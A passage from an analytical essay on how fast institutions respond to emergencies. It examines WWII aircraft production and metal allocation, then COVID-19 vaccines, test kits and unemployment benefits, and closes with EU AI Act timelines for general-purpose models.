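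Industry beat the 1940 target by a wide margin but missed the higher targets Roosevelt set in January 1942. He asked for 60,000 planes that year and 125,000 in 1943, and factories built about 48,000 and 86,000. People often add that experts had called the 1940 target impossible. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, writes that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought the country lacked the capacity to meet it. But his footnote links their estimate to the "feasibility dispute", an argument in 1942 about much larger programs. The targets in force when they gave their warning were therefore the ones industry missed.

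### How aircraft plants responded to extra orders

It is hard to tell whether large orders made plants more productive, because the government preferred to buy from plants that it expected to deliver quickly. In the published version of his study, Ilzetzki (2024) looked for changes in demand that were unrelated to any particular plant. The military chose among broad types of aircraft mostly according to the course of the war. Britain needed fighters in 1940 and 1941, American commanders wanted bombers after Pearl Harbor, and later ground campaigns in the Pacific and Italy required transport planes. If a plant's bomber orders rose when every other bomber plant's did, its own efficiency was probably not the reason.

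The data are unusually good because manufacturers had to send the Army Air Forces a detailed report every month, and auditors checked it. Ilzetzki's 2023 draft covers 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 combinations of plant and model. For each combination, the plant reported how many hours of labor had gone into the last plane it delivered that month. Ilzetzki predicted demand for each combination from other plants' output of the same broad type of aircraft, then measured how the combination's productivity changed over the following year.

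In the published version, a 1 percent increase in demand raised output per hour by about 0.5 percent after twelve months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.76. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, rose by about the same amount. Earlier estimates were smaller, at 0.2 percent in Ilzetzki's 2021 slides and one-third of a percent in the 2023 draft. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. A simple comparison of demand and later productivity shows almost no effect (0.03 percent).

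If the published figure is right, the hours needed per plane fall by about 0.5 percent for each 1 percent increase in orders, an elasticity of about −0.5. If a plant's orders doubled and its workforce stayed the same, filling them would take about 41 percent longer, instead of twice as long. Argentine shops responded similarly to inflation, but the pressure on aircraft plants came from the number of planes ordered, not the pace of a technology.

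Productivity rose more with demand in plants that were already busy. Ilzetzki divided plants by how intensively they were using their buildings and equipment early in the war. For each percent of extra demand, productivity rose by about 0.28 percent in the less busy half and by about 0.24 percentage points more than that in the busier half. His explanation is that running a plant harder becomes increasingly expensive, so a busy plant gains more from finding a better method.

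Busy plants still had spare capacity, however. Utilization in the median plant peaked at 52 percent at the end of 1942, where 100 percent would mean running around the clock every day with as many workers as on a Monday morning. The usual peacetime figure was about 35 percent. The study therefore provides no evidence about what happens to a plant at its physical limit, and little about the overload thresholds in the earlier models.

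### Better methods instead of more effort

The most important change was in how plants built aircraft. Before the war, skilled workers made each plane largely by hand to the customer's specifications. During the war, many plants moved to production lines, on which workers assembled interchangeable parts in a fixed sequence. Ilzetzki and his assistants found from newspapers and company reports that nearly half the plants had adopted these methods by the end of the war. Nearly all the plants that adopted them had been running at high utilization.

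The share of labor hours that the median plant subcontracted also rose from 10 to 30 percent, which let companies hire workers in towns where labor was less scarce. Executives disagreed about whether subcontracting raised productivity, and some thought that supervising subcontractors was more trouble than it was worth.

Absenteeism was another obstacle. More than a quarter of Boeing's workers stayed home the day after Christmas 1943. North American Aviation's plant in Kansas City gave war bonds to workers with the best attendance and changed its schedule to allow more time off. Its absence rate fell from 8.2 percent at the start of 1943 to an average of 3.2 percent by 1945.

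Boeing's Seattle plant is the clearest evidence that the gains did not come mainly from individual skill. Output per hour on its B-17 bomber rose 240 percent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, even though the workforce became less skilled. Many experienced craftsmen had joined the military or become supervisors, and their replacements often stayed only a year or two. The plant split assembly into smaller sections so more people could work on a plane at once, and it delivered parts just before workers needed them.

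Unlike the hospital's speed-up, this one did not depend on extra effort. Average hours at the median aircraft plant fell from nearly 50 a week in 1942 to about 45, while productivity rose. An institution can stay faster if it speeds up by changing its methods rather than by working harder.

The planes may have become worse, and no general record of their quality survives to check this. A Senate committee confirmed in 1943 that a subsidiary of the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright had delivered defective engines. But Ilzetzki examined the centers that adapted new planes for the military and repaired their faults. If plants had been cutting corners to save time, these centers should have needed more workers as the plants' productivity rose. The few centers he could test did not need more.

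### Falling productivity in manufacturing as a whole

However, Field (2023) estimates in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about 11 percent in total. It had grown by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, and in 1948 it was still below its 1941 level.

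The main reason, in his view, is that the war suddenly forced companies to make different products. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, repeats one of Field's peacetime examples. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, it had to retool its entire production line, and its output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000, although the new car soon sold very well. Much of American industry went through a similar disruption during the war, while also facing shortages of materials and labor.

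Both findings can be true. Suppose a factory makes $100 worth of cars an hour before the war and then switches to tanks. It makes $40 worth of tanks an hour in its first year and $80 worth in its third. Productivity in tanks has doubled, but the factory is still 20 percent less productive than it was with cars. A study of tank production would therefore find rapid learning even when a study of the whole economy would find a decline.

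The methods also differ. Ilzetzki compared plants with one another in the same month, so a shortage that slowed all of them equally would not affect his estimate. He studied only one industry, which was already making aircraft when the war began, and says that his results have no bearing on the economy-wide decline.

Field's wartime figures are less certain than his comparison of 1941 with 1948. To measure output, he had to separate price increases from improvements in quality, and munitions had no ordinary market price. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24, but it flew farther and carried more. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, the price of bombers, adjusted for quality, hadn't risen, and productivity looks much better. Field acknowledges the problem and notes that the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. He adds that accounts of the war describe hoarding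 and stoppages, which would have lowered productivity however bombers are valued.

Mobilization could be fast even when productivity fell. From January 1942, monthly aircraft output rose to about 3.5 times its starting level, while labor and floor space rose to about 2.5 times theirs, so most of the increase came from more workers and larger factories. The government spent more to get weapons sooner and was willing to waste some labor and material.

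Researchers also disagree about how much of the learning lasted. Field argues that most of it concerned particular products, such as standardized cargo ships, that the country soon stopped making. Benkard (1999), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied a later aircraft maker and found that production experience fades over time and only partly carries over to the next model. By contrast, Ilzetzki found that busy plants with 10 percent more wartime production had about 1.3 percent more patent growth over the following decade than less busy plants. This effect is small, and other differences between the plants could explain it. An institution that learns to handle one crisis quickly may therefore have to relearn much of this for the next one.

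### Five agencies in three years

The government was slower to find a workable way of running all this. It created one coordinating agency after another, each partly to make up for the weaknesses of the last:

| Start | Agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| May 1940 | National Defense Advisory Commission | Seven advisers with no chairman and little power to give orders |
| January 1941 | Office of Production Management | Two heads, one from business and one from the labor unions |
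| August 1941 | Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | Decided who got scarce materials but relied on the previous office to carry out its decisions |
| January 1942 | War Production Board | Had broad powers, but the Army and Navy still placed their own orders |
| May 1943 | Office of War Mobilization | Settled disputes among the other agencies, but only after three years of mobilization |

The arrangement in late 1941 was especially awkward because Donald Nelson worked under William Knudsen at the Office of Production Management but was also executive director of the new board, whose decisions Knudsen's office had to follow. Roosevelt ended this in January 1942 by putting Nelson in charge of the War Production Board.

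The hardest task was dividing up scarce metal. From 1940, military buyers gave their important orders a priority rating, and suppliers were supposed to fill the highest-rated orders first. But any number of orders could have the top rating, and every buyer had a reason to ask for it. When too many orders had the top rating, A-1, officials split it into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. In 1942, they added AA ratings above those.

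Ratings can set the order in which buyers get steel, but they can't increase the supply. Suppose mills can produce 100 tons and buyers hold top-rated orders for 150. A third of the steel ordered won't arrive, and the ratings don't determine which buyers will go short. One tank maker may receive all its steel but no copper, and its half-built tanks will contain metal that another factory could have used. A sensible manager in this situation orders too much of everything and keeps the surplus, which makes the shortage worse.

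In mid-1942, the War Production Board tried having thousands of companies report how much metal they needed each quarter. The reports gave officials a better idea of total demand, but officials had difficulty telling which weapons the metal was for.

The system that finally worked was the Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942. It covered steel, copper and aluminum, and worked like a budget:

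1. The Army, the Navy and other major users estimated how much of each metal their programs would need in the coming quarter.
2. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each user a fixed amount.
3. Each user cut its programs to fit that amount and divided it among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed on shares to their subcontractors.

A buyer could no longer get more metal by declaring an order urgent. It had to give up something else.

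The plan began in April 1943 and was fully in force that July, a little over three years after Roosevelt appointed the advisory commission and eighteen months after he created the War Production Board. Field dates the peak of economic mobilization to November 1943, so the full plan was available for only about the last four months of the build-up. Factories had already increased production enormously under the earlier, flawed systems, so those systems must have worked to some extent. But even in a total war, the government took years to learn to allocate three metals, even though it could measure their supply in tons.

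The United States also neglected a danger that many people had foreseen, the loss of its natural rubber supply. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, Japan had cut off almost all of it by April 1942. The country could have prepared by stockpiling rubber, growing guayule (a shrub that contains it) or making a synthetic substitute, but at the time of Pearl Harbor it still produced very little synthetic rubber. The shortage reduced productivity and military strength. In Miller's terms, the failure to prepare was an omission, and it happened while the agencies responsible were already working on the emergency.

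### The feasibility dispute

In 1942, Nathan chaired the War Production Board's Planning Committee, and Kuznets led its statistical work. Kuznets had earlier helped create the US national income statistics, which made it possible to estimate how large a war program the economy could support. The committee added up what the military planned to buy and build, and compared the total with the materials, factories and workers that would be left after meeting essential civilian needs.

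By the fall, military plans for 1943 came to about $93 billion, while the board's planners thought that about $75 billion was feasible. They warned that asking for too much could reduce the number of finished weapons. For example, if five projects each need 30 tons of metal and only 100 tons are available, dividing the metal equally leaves all five unfinished. Canceling two projects at the start leaves enough metal to finish the other three.

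General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, dismissed the analysis and suggested hiding it from thoughtful people. The dispute was partly about power, because Kuznets had also proposed a council that would have given civilians more say over military programs. After heated meetings in October, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 program to about $80 billion in November. They had rejected the council but largely accepted the analysis. The cut came about ten months after Roosevelt announced his higher production targets.

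Ilzetzki mentions the dispute as an example of the common belief that an economy near full employment can't produce much more, and his results show that capacity isn't fixed. But they don't show that the military's original targets were feasible. A $93 billion program was 24 percent larger than a $75 billion one. Even if the whole economy had responded to pressure as strongly as the aircraft plants did, higher productivity would have covered only about half the difference. That assumption is generous, given Field's evidence that productivity was falling.

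The dispute is a rare case in which officials measured capacity and then slowed a program to fit it, as some might want to do with AI. They could count steel and workers fairly easily, an advantage few regulators have, since nobody can count an agency's ability to judge an unfamiliar hazard in the same way.

### What carries over to other institutions

Production sped up partly because plants kept the product the same, since frequent changes would have made production lines impractical. Ilzetzki describes how the military agreed to buy standard models and made most of its modifications afterwards, at separate centers. Aircraft still improved during the war, but plants could build thousands of nearly identical planes between design changes. An institution that has to keep up with a technology usually can't pause its development in this way, unless it has the power to slow the technology down.

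Mass production was also well established by 1942. Carmakers had used production lines for decades, and aircraft companies could hire their managers and copy their methods, although the change was still difficult. Regulators of AI may have no equally successful model to copy.

The country also had plenty of unused resources early in the mobilization. Unemployment was 10.9 percent when Germany invaded France (Rockoff). Field (2026) argues in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* that technical progress in the 1930s had already made the economy's potential output far higher in 1941 than in 1929. This spare capacity, which an agency with fully occupied staff lacks, helps explain how the United States could produce so many weapons while consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, stayed above its 1940 level throughout the war.

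Mobilization also had ample funding. Government purchases rose from 9 percent of the economy at the start of the war to 44 percent in 1945. Most aircraft contracts repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee, so companies could expand without worrying much about whether a new method would pay off. Regulators and courts rarely get such large budget increases, and even if they did, they would need time to train new staff.

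Wartime powers also removed obstacles that normally protect people. The government drafted millions of men, froze wages, rationed food and fuel, and stopped the production of civilian cars. In February 1942, ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed the order that the Army used to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and confine them without trial. Most were US citizens. The government acted quickly because it did not first show that any of these people were dangerous. Congress did not formally apologize until 1988.

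Cooperation had limits even with a shared enemy. Union leaders promised at the start of the war not to strike, but Ilzetzki cites a count of 4,956 strikes in 1944, more than in any earlier year. People are less likely to accept long hours and lost rights for a technology that keeps changing than for an emergency they expect to end.

Rockoff is nevertheless optimistic. If hard work and a great deal of money produced the wartime build-up, rather than a miracle, a country could do something similar again, for example to replace fossil fuels. That argument is reasonable for building things but weaker for governing them, since spending raised the output of steel and aircraft engines much faster than the agencies in Washington learned to allocate them. Americans also largely agreed after Pearl Harbor that they had to win the war, whereas there is no such agreement about what AI regulation should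 achieve or whether it is urgent.

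## The COVID-19 emergency: vaccines, tests and unemployment benefits

In 2020, the US government again faced an emergency in which money was hardly a limit, and its performance was uneven. It authorized a COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. But it also sent out test kits that most public laboratories could not use, and the state offices that pay unemployment benefits fell months behind. These three cases are easier to compare than steamboat laws and car laws because they share a country, a year and a cause. They suggest why one lag shrank while another grew, but we can't use them to estimate e because a virus isn't a technology.

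### Eleven months to a vaccine

Vaccines have usually taken around ten years to develop. The fastest before 2020, the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, took about four. The first COVID-19 vaccine to reach Americans came from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Scientists in China and Australia publish the genome | 0 |
| March 16 | A first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine in a small safety trial | 65 |
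| May 15 | The government announces Operation Warp Speed | 125 |
| July 27 | Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech begin large trials | 198 |
| November 9 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first results | 303 |
| November 20 | They ask the FDA for emergency authorization | 314 |
| December 11 | The FDA grants it | 335 |
| August 23, 2021 | The FDA gives the vaccine full approval | 590 |

The 335 days end when the FDA permitted the vaccine, when almost nobody outside the trials had received it. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US health and defense departments, aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of that month. All American adults became eligible only on April 19, 2021, 464 days after the genome was published. That is a better end date for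 measuring how long a working response took.

The 335 days are also the best result among six vaccine projects that had government contracts. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine a week after Pfizer's, followed by Janssen's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. It never authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine or the one from Sanofi and GSK. A single well-funded project would therefore probably take longer than eleven months or never be authorized.

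### How developers and the government saved time

Vaccine companies normally finish one stage before they pay for the next, because each stage is expensive and the vaccine may fail. In 2020, according to GAO, they combined or overlapped trial phases, ran some animal studies alongside human trials, and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Every company still collected safety and antibody data from a few volunteers before it began a trial with thousands.

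Overlapping stages can waste a great deal of money, because a company may pay to manufacture a vaccine that then fails. The US government took on much of this risk and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. It is hard to say how much this money sped up the first vaccine, because Pfizer paid for its own share of the development and its partner BioNTech had German government funding. The US government had agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorized the vaccine. This removed the risk of having no customer, but not the risk of failure.

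Funding did not end every shortage. One manufacturing site waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week. By December 2020, officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, a tool that had caused much trouble in 1942. This time they were favoring only a handful of vaccine makers, so the ratings were less likely to become meaningless.

The FDA also accepted less evidence than usual. For emergency authorization, the law requires a reasonable belief that a product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA asked for more than this for vaccines, including clear results from a large trial. The first two vaccines each showed about 95 percent efficacy, and the companies had monitored participants for about two months after the second dose. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine, with longer follow-up,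 more than eight months after authorizing it. The lower standard saved roughly eight months at most, because nobody had much reason to hurry the full approval once people could get the vaccine.

The rest of the time saved came from work that researchers and legislators had done years earlier. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule used in the first two vaccines, so that it provoked less inflammation. Other scientists had studied the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and had learned how to keep the spike protein, the vaccines' target, in a stable shape. Congress had created the emergency authority in 2004. The vaccines came fifteen years after Karikó and Weissman's paper, and no amount of spending in 2020 could have replaced that earlier research.

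The months saved can't be divided neatly among these causes, because the causes depended on one another. Early manufacturing saved time only because somebody was willing to pay for it, and paying was sensible only because earlier research had made success fairly likely.

### The steps that remained

The large trial was the longest step that remained, at 105 days from its start to the first results. Such a trial gives half the participants a vaccine and half a placebo, then waits for enough of them to fall ill. In Pfizer's final analysis, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had developed COVID-19. The groups were about the same size, so the efficacy was

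**1 − 8/162 = 95 percent**

If the virus had spread twice as fast, the trial would have collected these 170 cases in roughly half the time. The duration of this step therefore has an elasticity of about −1 with respect to the speed of the problem. But the three weeks between doses and the two months of safety monitoring would have taken just as long.

The FDA's advisory committee met on December 10, 31 days after the first results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites this wait as an example of a slow institutional schedule and suggests that the 15-day notice rule may explain it. The rule was probably only part of the reason, because FDA staff were also reviewing the application during the three weeks before the meeting. Britain's regulator, which had been reviewing data as they arrived, authorized the same vaccine on December 2. The American procedure therefore seems to have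 added about nine days. That delay was serious, with more than two thousand people dying every day, but it was less than 3 percent of the time since the virus's genome was published.

### The test kits of February 2020

The first test was even quicker than the vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually makes the country's first test for a new disease. The FDA authorized the CDC's COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020, one day after receiving the complete application and 24 days after the virus's genome was published. But this was a first response, and the test failed in most of the laboratories that received it.

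The CDC began shipping kits on February 6. Each laboratory had to check its kit before testing patients. Ten laboratories had reported a faulty component by February 10, and 26 had by February 12. On February 21, the CDC told the FDA that only seven public health laboratories were using the test. The FDA had assumed that dozens were, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a report by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the health department to which both agencies belong. On February 26, the FDA let laboratories leave out the faulty component, and the CDC began sending replacement kits two days later.

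According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the CDC gave the work on its first test kit to a research laboratory with two or three scientists, an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no written procedures for making test kits. The laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 experienced people and got about 13, some of them part-time, while other CDC units were trying to keep their own teams together.

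The laboratory also needed harmless copies of the virus's genetic material to check that the test worked. Outside companies could not start making these for at least two weeks, so the CDC unit that was already making the test's ingredients made them too. It normally kept the two jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the ingredients can make a test come back positive for everyone. An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that contamination during manufacturing had spoiled the kits. In its own analysis, the CDC could not determine whether the cause was contamination or a mistake in the process.

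Staff then shipped the kits before finishing quality control. NPR's *CDC Report*, based on an internal CDC review, says laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway.

Vaccine makers and the CDC both tried to save time by overlapping steps. Vaccine makers risked only money when they manufactured doses early, but the CDC overlapped two jobs that could ruin each other, then cut short the check that would have caught the problem. The replacements came 22 days after the first shipment. If infections doubled every four days, a plausible rate for an uncontrolled outbreak, they grew about 45-fold in that time, which is why a three-week lag could produce such a large gap.

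### An emergency power that slowed other laboratories

Other laboratories might have filled in for the CDC. A hospital laboratory could normally develop a test for its own patients without waiting for the FDA, which had mostly chosen not to enforce its approval rules for such tests. But after the health secretary declared on February 4 that the situation justified emergency authorizations for COVID-19 tests, the FDA expected these laboratories to get an authorization before using their tests. Congress had created the emergency power to speed up access to medical products, but in this case it added a step for these laboratories.

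How much delay the rule caused is less clear. Many laboratories didn't know that they could apply. Those that knew needed patient samples to prove that their tests worked, and hardly any had them. Of the 226 developers that told the HHS Office of Inspector General they had looked for such material, 77 percent had some difficulty getting it. According to the FDA, no developer except the CDC sent it a full set of patient data until the end of February. Without the rule, some laboratories would probably have started earlier, but with less assurance that their results were right.

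On February 29, the FDA let qualified laboratories use their own tests before it had reviewed them. Seven laboratories had notified the agency within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by May 11. The CDC's manufacturers also sped up and released more than ten million tests in the third week of March.

The FDA then overcorrected. On March 16, it let companies sell antibody tests, which detect signs of a past infection, without applying for authorization. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on sale, and many were inaccurate or fraudulent. The agency began requiring applications on May 4 and eventually removed more than 260 tests from its list. FDA officials later called the March policy "flawed", according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022).

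By then the FDA was also overloaded. GAO reports that developers had sent it over 100 requests to authorize tests by April 2020 and that the total passed 3,000 within another eighteen months. Emergency applications were short, at 100 to 200 pages instead of about 2,000, but there were far too many, and they often came from companies that had never dealt with the FDA. The FDA reports that its device center helped authorize over 600 devices for emergency use, more than ten times as many as in all earlier emergencies combined. Even so, in September 2021 laboratories were still using 370 tests that the agency had not reviewed. Its officials worried about this, but they did not start phasing out the policy that allowed it until November, 20 months after the shortage that had justified the policy.

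### Unemployment benefits

American states run unemployment insurance under the supervision of the federal Department of Labor. New claims rose from fewer than 0.3 million a week in mid-March 2020 to over 6 million two weeks later. This twentyfold increase in load was far larger than any faced by the hospitals and courts in the earlier studies.

Congress acted quickly. On March 27, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, it enacted extra weekly payments, longer benefits and a new program for self-employed people and others whom the ordinary system excludes. The states then had to set up these programs while handling the flood of ordinary claims. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) shows how the speed of first payments changed:

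| Month | Share of first payments made within 21 days |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 97% |
| June 2020 | 52% |
| April 2021 | 79% |
| October 2021 | 52% |
| February 2022 | 63% |

Among people who got a first unemployment payment, the share who had waited more than ten weeks rose from under 1 percent in March 2020 to 18 percent in February 2022. Some claimants relied on credit cards, retirement savings or food from charities while they waited.

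Like OSHA's average, these percentages leave out unfinished cases, here the people still waiting. When an office pays its oldest claims, its score gets worse even though it is catching up. This may partly explain the low figure in October 2021, when new claims had fallen back to about 0.3 million a week. An average can also hide long waits. *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response*, a state audit in Georgia, found that half of payments came within three weeks, but about 37,400 people waited more than 120 days for their first payment.

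The states had little spare capacity when the claims arrived. Federal funding for running the unemployment system had fallen by about a third between 2010 and 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Some states used computer systems that dated back to the 1970s, and few states had tested whether their systems could handle a large number of claims. States with older systems took about two weeks longer than the others to start one of the new programs and about a week longer to start another. States hired and borrowed staff but had to shorten training, which probably led to more mistakes.

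Unemployment offices seemed hopelessly slow to the people who waited longest, but they were doing far more work than ever before. Unemployment programs paid out about $849 billion from April 2020 through December 2021. The share of unemployed workers receiving benefits had been falling for decades and was 28 percent in 2019, but it reached 78 percent in 2020.

### Fraud and the slow recovery

States also saved time by checking less. At first, applicants to the new program only had to state that they had lost work because of the pandemic. Congress began requiring documents in December 2020, nine months after creating the program. By then, criminals had used stolen identities to file claims on a large scale.

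GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud from April 2020 to May 2023 totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. That is at least seven times what the government had committed to Operation Warp Speed by the end of 2020. States had recovered about $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Department of Labor objected to the sampling method and said the estimate was probably too high. It accepted, however, that fraud had been rampant early on.

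A broader measure, improper payments, also includes honest mistakes. Its rate rose from 9.2 percent in fiscal year 2020 to 18.9 percent in 2021. It was still 14.9 percent in 2025 (Miller, 2026, *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*).

Payment speed also recovered slowly. The Department of Labor wants states to make 87 percent of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state. Its *Building Resilience* (2025) puts the actual figure at 61.2 percent in fiscal year 2022 and 69.1 percent in 2023. Citizen Portal, a website that summarizes public meetings, reports that a legislative analyst in Delaware put the 2025 figure at about 83 percent nationally and about 50 percent in Delaware. New York had regularly met the standard before the pandemic, but New York Focus' *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’* (2025) found that the state's payments were still slower in July 2025 than before the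 pandemic, even though unemployment had returned to its earlier level.

Five years is a long time to clear one surge, so the states may also have lost capacity. The fraud gave them good reason to check identities more carefully, which takes time on every claim. The temporary staff and money were also gone. GAO put unemployment insurance on its list of high-risk government programs in 2022. It was still on the list in June 2026, when GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) noted that the Department of Labor had not finished carrying out its plan to transform the system.

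### Conditions that separated success from failure

Five differences between the cases could explain why the vaccine effort sped up so well and the others did not.

| Condition | Vaccines | Tests | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Years of research on mRNA and coronaviruses | An emergency law, but no procedures for making kits in the lead laboratory | Existing programs, many of them on old computers |
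| Spare capacity | About $13 billion for trials, factories and doses | Two or three scientists and some borrowed staff | Little, after a decade of shrinking budgets |
| Separate decisions | Six vaccine projects | One kit at first, then thousands of applications | Tens of millions of claims |
| Steps that people could overlap or drop | Many, mostly at a financial cost | Few, because quality control was essential | Eligibility checks, at the cost of fraud |
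| Goal | 300 million doses of a safe, effective vaccine | Wide access to accurate tests, with no national plan for providing it | Paying people quickly and paying only those who qualify |

The number of separate decisions seems especially important to an institution's speed, because two comparisons isolate it fairly well. In one, the FDA used the same emergency law for vaccines and tests. It could review each of the few vaccine applications closely and hold a public meeting about it, but more than 3,000 requests for tests overwhelmed it. But the vaccines also had other advantages, such as experienced companies that knew what the agency wanted.

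The other comparison is with the $1,200 payments that Congress granted to most adults in the same law as the extra unemployment benefits. Within three weeks, the Treasury had sent money to about 80 million people. It already had their tax returns and bank details, so it could apply one formula to everyone. Unemployment offices, by contrast, had to find out why each person had left a job and how much they had earned.

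Many members of Congress wanted to replace each worker's lost wages, but the states' computers could not easily calculate a different supplement for each person. Partly for this reason, Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits. This was faster, but it gave many low-paid workers more than they had earned in their jobs.

Still, three cases can't establish which of the five conditions matter. The vaccine effort had the advantage on all five, so any one of them, or several together, could explain its success. The cases are also famous because of how they turned out, and it is easy to find reasons for a success once it is known. A fairer test would rate many emergency programs on these conditions before anyone knew the results.

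The conditions do not guarantee success. The search for an HIV vaccine has had large budgets, decades of research, a small number of candidates and an obvious goal. In 1984, the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but none has been approved yet. The coronavirus was a much easier target because most people's immune systems can clear it, whereas HIV hides in the body and mutates quickly. Even within Operation Warp Speed, projects with similar advantages finished more than a year apart or not at all.

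The pandemic also tested how institutions handle a single large surge. A technology that keeps changing quickly would bring new problems before institutions had recovered from the last ones. The state unemployment offices, which needed more than five years to recover, would have been poorly prepared for a second surge in 2022.

### Whether the speed lasted

In 2021, the leaders of the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. This is ambitious, since the large COVID-19 vaccine trial alone took 105 days to give its first results. To meet the target, vaccine developers would need to have tested similar vaccines in people beforehand, so that a new one required much less evidence, or begin vaccinating before a large trial had finished.

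Recent outbreaks show that this kind of preparation can work. Rwanda began giving health workers an experimental vaccine nine days after it declared an outbreak of Marburg virus in September 2024. Uganda started a vaccine trial against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after declaring an outbreak in January 2025. In both cases, scientists had already developed a vaccine and made some doses. Neither outbreak produced enough cases to show whether the vaccines worked.

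Having a vaccine doesn't ensure that people get it quickly. When the World Health Organization declared mpox an international emergency in August 2024, a vaccine had been on the US market for five years. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the outbreak was worst, gave its first doses 52 days after the declaration. Most of that wait was for donations, approvals and delivery, and faster laboratory work would not have shortened it.

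The United States has since withdrawn some of the support behind its success with COVID-19 vaccines. In August 2025, the health department said it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, and it had already canceled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and said the money would go to other types. Many vaccine scientists disagreed, partly because developers can adapt mRNA to a new virus quickly. The FDA had also announced in May 2025 that it would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving COVID-19 boosters for healthy people under 65.

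Other changes affect what happens after the FDA acts. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025. In January 2026, the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child. Medical organizations challenged several of these changes in court. Although the emergency authority of 2004 is still law and the FDA could again authorize a vaccine quickly, the research, the purchase orders and the advice to doctors depend on decisions that a later government can reverse.

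The legal obstacle to testing in February 2020 may have disappeared. In March 2025, a federal court in Texas ruled that the FDA can't regulate a test as a medical device if a laboratory developed it for its own use. Laboratories might therefore start testing sooner in another emergency, but tests that nobody checks first can be inaccurate, as some of the antibody tests were.

A vaccine developed quickly also needs public trust, because it protects few people if most refuse it. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who would definitely or probably take a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, and most people worried more that approval would go too fast than too slowly. The share rose to 60 percent in late November, after the first trial results. People were evidently suspicious of a rushed approval, but good trial results reassured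 some of them.

The longer decline in trust is harder to explain. Pew found that the share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, then recovered slightly to 76 percent a year later. In polls by the health research organization KFF, trust in the CDC's vaccine information fell from 63 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in September 2025. School closures, vaccine mandates and party politics may all have contributed to the first decline. The second came long after the emergency authorizations, while the government itself was questioning vaccines. These polls cannot be used to determine how much of the loss came from moving fast in 2020, but officials who next need people to accept a hurried vaccine will start with less trust than they had then.

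## Institutions dealing with AI since 2023

The pandemic brought institutions one very large surge of work, whereas AI keeps changing while institutions respond to it. AI companies have kept releasing more capable models since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For example, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

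### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. It had no rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many tasks. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations.

| Event | Date | Months since ChatGPT's release |
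|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers agree on the main text | December 2023 | 12 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 32 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 44 |

The last date best marks the start of a working response, although the duties had some effect before then. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies signed a code of practice on assessing and reducing risks, and the Commission's AI Office discussed compliance with them. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to demand access to a model, make a company withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

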